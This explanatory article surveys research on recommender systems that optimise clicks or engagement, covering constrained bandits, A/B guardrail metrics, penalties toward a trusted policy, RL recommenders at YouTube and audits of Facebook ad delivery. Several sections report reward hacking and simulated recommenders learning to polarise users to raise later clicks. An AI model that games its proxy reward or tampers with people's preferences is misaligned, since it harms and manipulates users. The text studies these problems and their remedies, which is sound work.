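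A second test used data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The constraint barred the system from prescribing the drug to certain patients, but the system earned reward for prescribing the right dose, so more reward meant more violations. With a weight of 0.25, the system broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions. This test is closer to the headline example, because C's extra clicks also come with its harm.

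Unlike a cap on complaints, this method can work when nobody measures harm after launch. But the teacher must recognise the harm, and the system's features must be able to distinguish harmful options from harmless ones. In the film test they could, because genre and age defined the violations. If a headline system's only features were topic and length, it would give an honest headline and a false one the same score whenever both features matched, however many examples the teacher had marked.

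### Limits on each type of content

Bandits tend to end up showing each kind of user whatever that kind of user clicks on most. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, restrict this by sorting content into groups and bounding each group's share of what a user sees:

ℓᵢ ≤ (probability of showing an item from group i to a user of type s) ≤ uᵢ

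The bounds apply to every type of user in every round, so the system cannot meet them on average by showing one political side to half its users and the other side to the rest. In the paper's example, neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may exceed 75% of anyone's feed. A Republican then sees at least 25% Democratic-leaning articles, but the system can still choose the ones that reader is most likely to click.

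Their algorithms choose only among probability distributions that satisfy the bounds, so they stay within the bounds even while learning. The proofs concern how quickly the algorithms approach the best policy within the bounds. In a simulation with two groups of content, guaranteeing each group a quarter of the feed lowered the average reward by about 0.025, where the best item earned 0.82. In *Controlling Polarization in Personalization*, Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2019) let users set the limits themselves and tested this version on conservative and liberal news articles.

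In the earlier film-artwork example, this method could have reduced the difference between what Black and other members saw without recording anyone's race. The unconstrained policy showed the picture of two Black supporting actors to 60% of Black members and 10% of others. If each picture had to make up between 25% and 75% of what every viewing-history group sees, group 1 would get the supporting actors 75% of the time and group 2 would get them 25% of the time. Black members would then see that picture 55% of the time and other members 30%, so the gap would fall from 50 percentage points to 25.

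Someone would first have had to label the pictures by whether they showed the leads, which is unlikely to happen before anyone suspects a problem. The framework also allows unlimited personalisation within a group. The three headlines belong to the same article and would normally carry the same political label, so a limit on political content would not affect which one is chosen.

Choosing the bounds is difficult even when the labels exist. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) calls this an important open problem, because asking users for their limits may be neither feasible nor desirable. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (2023) makes a similar objection to fixing bounds for each type of content in advance.

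### Guardrail metrics in A/B tests

A guardrail metric is a measure that a change must not worsen by more than a set margin, however much it improves the main metric. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses them. In one example, a team tries to increase minutes of music played and uses minutes of podcasts played as the guardrail, so that music does not gain merely by displacing podcasts.

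The core rule in Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a summary of that work, is to release a change if it significantly improves at least one success metric and is "non-inferior" on every guardrail. Spotify also checks all these metrics for significant declines and tests the quality of the experiment itself, for instance by checking whether the two groups are the expected sizes.

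A change passes a non-inferiority test only if there is evidence that any harm is smaller than the margin. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, contrasts this with an inferiority test, which a change passes if there is no significant evidence of harm. Small experiments rarely produce significant evidence of harm, so nearly every change tested in one passes. Suppose the margin is 1% and the estimated change in podcast minutes is −0.3%, with a confidence interval from −1.4% to +0.8%. The change passes the inferiority test because the interval includes zero, but fails the non-inferiority test because the loss could be more than 1%. With four times as many users and the same estimate, the interval would shrink to between −0.85% and +0.25%, and the change would pass both.

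An experiment with more guardrails needs more users. Power here is the chance that a harmless change passes a test. With ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, a harmless change passes all ten only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power for each test, which takes roughly 2.2 times as many users at the usual 5% significance level. A company without enough users may drop some guardrails or widen the margins of harm they allow. According to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, inexperienced teams tend to set margins either so tight that they block good features or so loose that they miss real harm.

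### Why Spotify keeps bandits out of product tests

Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* explains why Confidence, the testing software that Spotify uses and sells, does not offer bandits for product experiments. The main reason is that a bandit maximises a single number. Spotify reports from its fifteen years of experiments that optimising one metric in real time produces an apparent win "while something unmeasured quietly declines". A bandit can also send more users to a version that damages a metric outside its reward. It gives poor estimates of effect sizes too, because it stops showing the losing version and changes the shares of traffic during the test.

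Standard bandits have no guardrails, but the constrained bandits described above have built-in limits. More importantly, Spotify recommends bandits for choosing headlines, arguing that a slightly worse headline does no lasting harm. This assumes that the headlines differ only in how well they work, but headline C works better than the others because it deceives people.

### The case that guardrails suffice

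Experimenters have a good argument for guardrails. Random assignment lets a team that tracks uninstalls and support requests catch a harmful change without having foreseen the harm or understanding how it happens. If deceived readers cancelled their subscriptions, nobody would need to label headline C as deceptive. When a guardrail metric worsens, the team still decides whether the gain justifies it, though Spotify makes certain guardrails compulsory for shared parts of its app.

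Spotify reports, on a page that promotes its product, that it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. If the figure is accurate, the guardrails change many decisions, though Spotify would presumably have dropped some of these experiments anyway because their success metric did not improve. The figure also does not measure how much harm the guardrails missed.

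Broad measures are slow to pick up a specific harm. Suppose that 1% of readers cancel during a test, and that one in a hundred misled readers cancels as a result. Each reader sees one headline once. Since C misleads 1.2 more readers per 100 than B, it raises the cancellation rate from 1% to 1.012%. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 8.6 million readers per headline. Detecting that C gets more clicks takes about 1,700, so the test can show the gain in clicks thousands of times sooner than the loss of subscribers.

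Small losses can also accumulate. A change that reduces podcast minutes by 0.4%, with a confidence interval of 0.55 points either way, passes both an inferiority test and a non-inferiority test with a 1% margin. Twenty-five such changes would reduce podcast minutes by about 10%, and the tests would miss the combined loss because each compares the new version only with the one before it. That many tests is realistic for a large company, since 58 teams at Spotify ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in 2025. Keeping a small group of users on an old version for a year would reveal the combined loss, if the company measured the right metric.

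### Dissatisfaction that builds up

Some harms appear only after an experiment has ended. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app whose users gradually become more or less satisfied. Each item brings the app some revenue and gives the user a good or bad experience, but an item that earns more may not give a better experience. The user's satisfaction x is the sum of these experiences so far. An active user stays active with probability f(x), which never falls as satisfaction rises. An inactive user returns with the lower probability (1 − c)f(x), where c is the "friction" against coming back. For example, if f(x) is 0.8 and c is 0.5, an active user stays active with probability 0.8 and an inactive user returns with probability 0.4.

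In this model, a company that maximises its app's long-run revenue has some reason to avoid annoying users, even without a constraint. This supports using retention as a guardrail or as part of the reward. But the strength of the incentive depends on friction, meaning how hard it is to win users back. Calvano and colleagues show that higher friction lowers the app's revenue but can increase engagement, because the company does more to keep users satisfied when they are harder to win back. They note that push notifications may lower friction. Easy re-engagement could therefore weaken a company's reason to treat users well, although the paper does not show how common this is.

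In the model, a good experience is one that makes people more likely to stay, so a harm that keeps them using the app, such as a compulsive habit, would count as satisfaction. A retention guardrail has the same weakness and would allow a change that caused such a harm. Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier model by other researchers that required users' expected future benefit to stay positive, but object that it assumes users know what the app is going to do.

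### Staying close to a trusted policy

The methods so far require someone to name a harm, or at least a measure that would show it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan point out in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that constraints only move the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints. They propose starting from a base policy whose behaviour is already acceptable and penalising the system for departing from it, a kind of penalty known as regularisation.

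They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In a motorway simulation, for example, average speed was a good proxy for short journey times when cars drove as people normally do. A system that maximised average speed made self-driving cars block the entry ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

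The penalised objective is

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(π‖π₀), with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J(π, R̃) is the proxy reward that policy π earns, π₀ is the base policy, and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under π₀. The χ² term measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. For a bandit with no user features, it is the sum of π(a)²/π₀(a) over all arms, minus 1, so it becomes very large when the new policy relies on an arm that the base policy hardly used. A weaker correlation means a heavier penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this objective gives a lower bound on the true reward, and a policy chosen this way cannot do worse than the base policy if the correlation is right.

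For the headlines, let the true reward be the value defined earlier, satisfied readers minus misled ones. This is 3.8 per 100 views for A, 4.6 for B and 4.2 for C. Suppose the editors' usual policy shows A 20% of the time, B 75% and C 5%. Under this policy, the average value is 4.42 per 100 views, and clicks and value have a correlation of about 0.51.

| Policy | A | B | C | Clicks | Value | Misled readers |
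|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' usual policy | 20% | 75% | 5% | 4.90 | 4.42 | 0.24 |
| Clicks alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.00 | 4.20 | 1.40 |
| Clicks with the penalty | 0% | 79% | 21% | 5.42 | 4.52 | 0.45 |

Results are per 100 views. Maximising clicks alone is reward hacking by the definition above, since value falls below 4.42. The penalty prevents this, and value rises slightly. However, the number of misled readers nearly doubles, because the guarantee covers total value and not any particular harm, so the gains of readers who benefit from B can offset the losses of readers misled by C.

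The calculation also needs the correlation, which the site can estimate only by asking a sample of readers whether they felt misled. If the site wrongly assumed a correlation of 0.9, λ would fall by half and the formula would put all the traffic on C. The site therefore still has to measure what matters, but a survey under the old policy is enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, none of them a recommender. In the motorway setting, the true reward (in thousands, higher is better) was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.4 for a system that optimised speed alone and −1.15 with the penalty. The results with the penalty are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. Designers who cannot see the true reward would have to rely on the formula or guess, although the method did well over a fairly wide range of strengths.

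The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a penalty on unusual doses did not improve on the base policy, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous blood-sugar levels. A penalty on unusual combinations of blood-sugar level and dose worked much better. The two penalties are identical for bandit algorithms, whose choices do not affect later situations. A recommender that plans many steps ahead could make choices that each look ordinary but together lead a user into a situation the base policy never would.

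*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. Robust optimisation generally means choosing the policy that has the best worst-case outcome across all the possibilities the designers cannot rule out. The news site would consider every relationship between clicks and readers' interests that is consistent with the survey, including ones where the most clickable headline is the most harmful.

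Staying close to a trusted policy discourages unfamiliar behaviour, which offers some protection against harms that nobody has measured, but not against harms that the trusted policy already causes. If the editors had always shown C to a quarter of their readers, the penalty would discourage the system from stopping. The guarantee also covers only actions that the trusted policy sometimes takes, so it excludes a headline that a language model has just written, which the editors' policy could never have shown.

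## 2018 to 2022: systems that plan over many steps, and the worry that they change the user

Engineers often treat clickbait as a result of optimizing for the short term. A misleading headline gets a click but may make the reader less likely to return, so a system that also counts later clicks should avoid it without anyone having to define deception. YouTube made a similar change in 2012, when it switched its target from clicks to viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users kept coming back.

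A system that plans further ahead will drop headline C from the earlier example only if enough misled readers leave. Suppose the site always shows headlines like B, and 1% of readers leave for good after each view. The average reader then stays for 100 views and clicks 5 times. With headlines like C, readers click on 7% of views, so C gets fewer clicks per reader than B only if more than 1.4% of readers leave after each view. C misleads 1.2 more readers per 100 views than B does, so more than a third of these extra misled readers would have to leave. If half of them leave, C gets 4.4 clicks per reader, and a system that plans far enough ahead drops it. If one in a hundred leaves, C gets 6.9 clicks per reader and beats B however far ahead the system plans.

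### REINFORCE and SlateQ at YouTube

Google's engineers tested two RL recommenders on YouTube and published accounts of both in 2019. One used REINFORCE, a learning rule from 1992 that makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which describes a recent recommender of the same type, gives the rule as

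∇J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ)]

Here π(aₜ | xₜ) is the probability of recommending item aₜ to a user with history xₜ, Rₜ is the discounted reward from step t to the end, and ∇J(π) is the direction in which to adjust the policy. If someone watches a cooking video and then three more videos, the cooking video gets credit for all four.

The recommender learns from logs of what an earlier system showed, and these logs overrepresent what that system favoured. The engineers corrected for this by weighting each logged example by π(a | x)/β(a | x), where π is the new policy and β is the earlier one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the earlier policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the new policy chose each item in proportion to its reward times its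 frequency in the logs, which works out to about 14% for each of the two middle items and under 5% for the best one. With the correction, the new policy found the best item. The engineers then tested the changes on YouTube one after another, using each improved version as the control for the next.

The other recommender, SlateQ, which *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduced, deals with pages that offer several videos at once. Even three videos from ten candidates make 120 possible sets, too many to learn about separately on a site with millions of videos. SlateQ therefore builds the value of a set from the values of its items:

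value of the set = Σᵢ (probability that the user picks item i) × (long-term value if the user picks it)

For example, a user might pick a cooking video 30% of the time, with each pick leading to 20 minutes of viewing over the following days, and a news video 10% of the time, with each pick leading to 60 minutes. The pair is worth 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 12 minutes. The formula assumes, as *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) summarises, that the user picks one item and that only that item affects the reward and what happens next. This leaves out some real influences, such as the effect of a thumbnail that upsets people who don't click on it.

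In a live test on YouTube's homepage, the engineers used a cautious form of SlateQ. It estimated how much viewing would follow each video under the existing policy, then improved that policy by one step. This was far less ambitious than searching for the best possible plan over months.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wrote that reinforcement learning (RL) recommenders had brought significant performance gains at YouTube, Meta and elsewhere. But Gilbert and colleagues wrote in the same year that social media sites still largely relied on ordinary machine learning retrained on watch histories, though Google was pushing towards RL.

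### Why platforms rank by engagement

Platforms rank posts by predicted engagement because this brings users back. In experiments, feeds ranked this way typically have between 1% and 9% more daily active users in the long run than feeds that show the newest posts first. Users also spend at least 10% more time on them, and sometimes far more. When Meta tried chronological feeds for three months in 2020, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Companies generally care more about keeping users than about clicks and replies, but they often give teams clicks and replies as targets because those are easier to measure.

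The same concern for retention also gives platforms a reason to show less clickbait. Misleading headlines, spam and posts written to solicit reactions score well on predicted engagement but disappoint people. Long-run retention rose in most of Facebook's experiments that showed users less of this material.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of content. Nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics often raise both engagement and retention, and platforms that reduce them often lose users. Many users also say in surveys that they like this material, so removing it is hard to defend as giving people what they want.

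### Tampering with the user

A system that counts later rewards can increase them by serving users better, but also by changing users so that they are easier to serve. Arguments for a longer horizon usually treat users' tastes as fixed. In 2017, Albanie and colleagues imagined a feed that disrupts a student's sleep because tired students buy more energy drinks. A system that counted only the next sale would not be rewarded for disrupting the student's sleep.

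*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) sets out the problem with a causal diagram. At each step, the system takes an action A (a recommendation), which affects the next state S (the system's record of recommendations and clicks). The state determines the reward R. The diagram also needs a variable θ for the user's actual interests, which the system never observes. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

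The diagram contains two kinds of path from an action to a reward:

- A → S → R: the system recommends something the user likes, and the user clicks.
- A → θ → S → R: the recommendation changes what the user likes, and the user clicks more on later recommendations.

Designers want the system to use only the direct path, but a reward based on clicks counts both. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system can affect θ and doing so would raise its expected reward. They say that a trained system actually exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not change users' interests.

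They tested this with a simulated recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the other two. Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises by a random factor, up to a limit of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on studies that found people became more polarised after seeing opposing views on social media, though they call their version greatly simplified.

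With an invented factor of 1.1 per article, it is easy to work out what a far-sighted system would do with the strong-left user.

| Right-wing articles shown first | Click rate on left-wing articles afterwards | Expected clicks from 30 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 12.0 |
| 3 | 53% | 14.7 |
| 7 | 75% | 18.0 |
| 15 | 75% | 12.8 |

Showing the first right-wing article lowers expected clicks by 0.3 but raises them by 0.04 for every later left-wing recommendation, so the total gain exceeds the loss after eight of those recommendations. A system that optimizes only the next step would never show the article.

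Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender by Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. With centrists, whom the simulation did not allow it to polarise, it followed their existing interests. The pattern also appeared with simulated users it had not been trained on.

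A much simpler policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the sequence and then stayed with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly settled on tampering even though a policy that did not deliberately tamper was nearly as good. But if tampering earns so little extra, a company would lose little by preventing it.

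Prevention is difficult. Researchers have proposed remedies for systems that tamper with their own reward function, but a recommender can change the user without altering its reward function (one point per click). One remedy that might also work for recommenders is to model the user's interests and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of actual clicks. Changing the user would then not increase the system's reward. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting few political articles, because the model would still describe their old interests.

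### How an outer loop reveals a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that making a system short-sighted, by setting γ to 0 so that only the next reward counts, can fail to prevent tampering. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A recommender could cause it by changing users' interests or by leading some users to leave.

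An incentive is hidden from a learner if the learner would never adopt the rewarded behaviour, however long it trained. A short-sighted recommender could benefit from driving away users who are hard to predict, but it would not learn to do so if its training never included that effect. The incentive remains, and a change to the training method may reveal it.

Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows.

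| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more in the current round, whatever the previous move was, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating here means giving up reward now to create a better situation later, as the political recommender did, so a properly short-sighted learner should defect.

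Short-sighted learners trained on their own almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best, and makes small random changes to their settings. Many of the resulting learners cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate faced better situations, scored higher and were copied, even though no individual learner was looking ahead. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

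A short-sighted learner could fail even without the outer loop. Q-learning with γ set to 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so most of its data on cooperating came from rounds that followed cooperation, which made cooperating look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues built a toy news site to see what this might mean for a recommender. Showing an article on a topic increased a user's interest in that topic, and users visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. The recommender's score was its accuracy in predicting clicks. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster and users' interests changed more. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. The researchers had built these influences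 into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that population-based training made the recommender exploit them more. This happened only among learners more than 60% accurate, perhaps because less accurate ones could not detect the incentive.

The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to near its original level in most settings, though cooperation still reached 20% in some. The remedy did not work well on the toy news site.

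A company could create a similar outer loop by hand. If it tests several short-sighted recommenders and keeps the one with the best retention after three months, it selects for whatever those recommenders did to users over those months. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". An A/B test normally keeps each user on the same version for the whole test, so a version that makes its users easier to engage gets better results. The selection is weaker than in an automated tuning loop because the company chooses among far fewer versions. Still, knowing that the deployed algorithm is a contextual bandit is not enough to determine what the whole process optimises.

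### Estimating and penalising changes in preferences

Carroll and colleagues proposed that before companies deploy a recommender, they estimate how it would change its users. Their method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and an item as another list, xₜ. The value of the item to the user is uₜᵀxₜ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The company never sees uₜ, only which items it showed and which one the user chose.

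The method has three steps. First, the company trains a neural network on past choices to estimate each user's next preferences. An assumed rule for how people choose converts these estimates into predicted choices, and training brings the predictions closer to the choices people made. Next, the company simulates a new recommender by repeatedly having it offer items, drawing a choice from the model and adding that choice to the user's history. Finally, it compares the simulated preferences with "safe shifts", the preference changes it regards as acceptable. One candidate is how preferences would develop if the user received random items, which the researchers treat as an approximation to having no recommender.

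They measure the distance from a safe shift as

D = Σₜ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks under the new recommender. Suppose a user's interest in celebrity gossip would have stayed at 0.4 under random recommendations but rises to 0.9 under the new recommender. Each gossip item the user picks then adds 0.5 to D. A recommender trained to keep D low gains little from creating interests that it can then satisfy.

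In a simulation where the researchers knew the users' true preferences, an RL recommender pushed everyone's preferences towards one point. A short-sighted recommender did this too, but less strongly. When users were shown random items, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. By the researchers' measure, the RL recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one penalised for such shifts. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The learned model predicted changes in preferences almost as well as a method given the true rules.

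The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to change users' preferences, but it changed them as a side effect of repeatedly showing people what they were most likely to choose. Keeping γ at 0 may therefore remove a reason for manipulation without preventing users' preferences from changing.

If someone discovers jazz through a recommender and comes to love it, the distance measure D would count that change as a deviation. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless policies. D can also miss real losses. If a user loses interest in gardening because the recommender stopped showing it, D may not change, because it counts only preferences for the items the user picks. They say other measures could replace D.

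### When long sessions misread what people want

Engagement can also mislead a platform even if users don't change. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

Their model, which they circulated in 2022, gives each user an impulsive side and a reflective side. If an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user continues automatically. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place, and it takes into account that the user may get stuck there. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants. It has four quantities:

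- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could gain by doing something else instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. After that, the impulsive side keeps the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. For anyone who visits, the averages are therefore

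net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The user stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. The following illustration uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds genuine interest longer | 0.67 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Moreish | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
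| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Longest session the user will accept | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from two items to three. One raises the user's net benefit from 4 to 6, and the other lowers it to 3, but an A/B test that measures session length gives the same result for both. If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, sessions grow until p reaches 0.8, where the user's net benefit is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, sessions are always longest where net benefit is zero.

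Some moreishness can be good for the user if more moreish items are also more enjoyable. When v = 3 + p, the net benefit rises to a peak of about 4.2 at p = 0.29, then falls back to zero at a p of about 0.85. Sessions keep getting longer throughout this range. Longer sessions therefore indicate a greater benefit only until p reaches 0.29, and session length alone does not show when p has passed that point.

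The model assumes that the platform aims only to benefit its users, so the pursuit of profit does not explain the result. The platform goes wrong by assuming that people do what they want. Counting returning users might not reveal the problem, because a user whose net benefit has fallen from 4 to 1 still has a reason to visit.

Long-run usage carries some information because a user's reflective side decides whether to visit. Users with better alternatives leave first. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the platform has probably become more moreish. This signal is weaker when users arrive without deciding to, for example through a video embedded on another site.

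To tell the cases apart, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had meant to stay, or inserting a break into the feed. If many people leave as soon as the break appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. Survey questions about the content itself are less reliable, because platforms have found that the answers tend to follow engagement and that people often rate misinformation as informative.

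### From simulated users to real ones

These papers show what certain systems would do if people behaved like the simulated users, but none tests the effect on real users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Kasirzadeh and Evans say that their simulation is highly abstract compared with a commercial recommender and reveals less about how tampering would appear in a real setting. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, and says the work is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening.

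The crude user models affect some conclusions more than others. The claim that rewarding future clicks also rewards changing users in ways that increase clicks needs only two plausible assumptions: that recommendations affect people, and that those effects influence later clicks. Claims about what a system would do depend much more on the details of the user model. In the political simulation, a right-wing article reliably made left-wing users click more on left-wing articles, and the system could practise on simulated users as often as necessary. If right-wing articles had made those users close the app instead, the same algorithm would have learned not to show them.

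A real recommender also has a harder learning problem than a simulated one, because it learns from logs in which one video's effect on a person's clicks weeks later may be tiny compared with the effect of everything else in those weeks. YouTube's SlateQ test, which improved an existing policy by one step, was much less likely to discover a plan to polarise people than a Q-learner in a simulation with three sources. But the logs cover an enormous number of users, and a system can learn a weak pattern from enough data without anyone noticing.

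Ordinary contextual bandits do not optimise over their influence on users, so they have no incentive for the kind of plan Kasirzadeh and Evans observed, unless someone tunes or selects them on long-term results. They can still change users by accident, or keep them engaged with content that leaves them wanting more.

A company could test for lasting changes in users by randomly assigning them to a short-sighted or a far-sighted recommender for several months, then showing both groups the same randomly chosen items and comparing what they pick. Comparing clicks during those months would not be enough, because clicks could rise by the same amount whether a recommender found better items or made its users easier to please.

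## 2019 to 2026: outsiders try to audit systems that keep learning

Only the company that runs a recommender can randomly assign its users to different versions of it, so outside researchers have to work with what the product lets any customer do. On Facebook, for example, they have bought ads to study how the site decides who sees each ad.

### Facebook's ad delivery

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience and a budget. Each time Facebook can show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on Facebook's prediction of how relevant each ad is to the user. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on ads to test whether this process skews who sees an ad by gender or race when the advertiser has not asked for it.

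Researchers ran ads at the same time with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. The ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so any consistent difference in who saw them had to come from the ads themselves. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75% male on average, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90% female.

The researchers then ran the ads with a link, a blank picture and no text. The bodybuilding ad's audience was 48% male and the cosmetics ad's was 40% male. Adding a headline and text made little difference, but adding the original pictures restored the full gap.

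The two ads reached different proportions of men and women from the start, which suggests that Facebook had not learned the difference from clicks on them. When the researchers swapped the ads' pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates as before.

To test whether software was analyzing the pictures, the researchers took five that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made them 98% transparent. Users and anyone reviewing the ads beforehand would see only white squares, but the files still contained the pictures. When the ads targeted all American users, the audience was about 60% men for the "male" pictures and about 45% men for the "female" ones, much the same as when the pictures were visible.

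The skew also affected ads for jobs and housing, where United States law prohibits discrimination. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for janitor job ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Some housing ads had an audience that was 72% Black, while others had one that was 51% Black. Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience, but it does report their region. The researchers therefore uploaded lists of North Carolina voters, whose race is on public record, and arranged them so that a viewer's region indicated the viewer's race.

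Some skew in who sees an ad arises without any prediction about its content. When Ali and colleagues ran one ad with different budgets, its audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of those auctions. This effect doesn't change the study's comparisons between ads, because their budgets were equal.

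This was a controlled comparison, which Netflix's subscribers could not make when they complained about its artwork. It shows that Facebook's system skewed these particular ads, but it does not show how job ads fare in general or which detail of a picture the software responded to.

### Meta's settlement and the system it built

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled US Department of Justice allegations of discriminatory advertising and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting Variance Reduction System and tests it from outside the company.

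The system compares two shares for each demographic group g. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ad views that people in the target audience received in the last 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of the views of this particular ad. The gap between them is

variance = ½ Σ |eligible share of g − delivered share of g|

For example, if women have an eligible share of 60% and a delivered share of 75%, the variance is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 15%. To close the gap, 15% of the ad's views would have to go to men instead of women.

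Meta closes the gap by changing bids. An ad's value in the auction is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user takes the desired action, plus a score for the ad's quality. Suppose the bid is 2, the estimated chance for a certain man is 2% and the quality score is 0.01. The ad's value is 0.05, and it loses to a rival worth 0.06. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 raises the value to 0.07, and the ad wins. The module that adjusts bids receives the latest variance and a list of numbers that summarises the user, but not the user's race or gender. To measure the variance by race, Meta estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes.

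The settlement requires that variance be no more than 10% by gender for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and no more than 10% by race for 81% of them. An outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, checks compliance every four months. Meta proposes the reviewer, subject to the department's consent, and pays it. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, but it runs no test ads and has little way to check the totals.

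Imana and colleagues switched the system on and off by changing how ads were declared. They took ads for things other than housing, such as a hair product and golf, and ran each twice, declaring one copy to be a housing ad. Across 36 such pairs, half measuring race and half gender, the system worked as promised. In all 18 race pairs, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Variance by gender was mostly below 5% even without the system.

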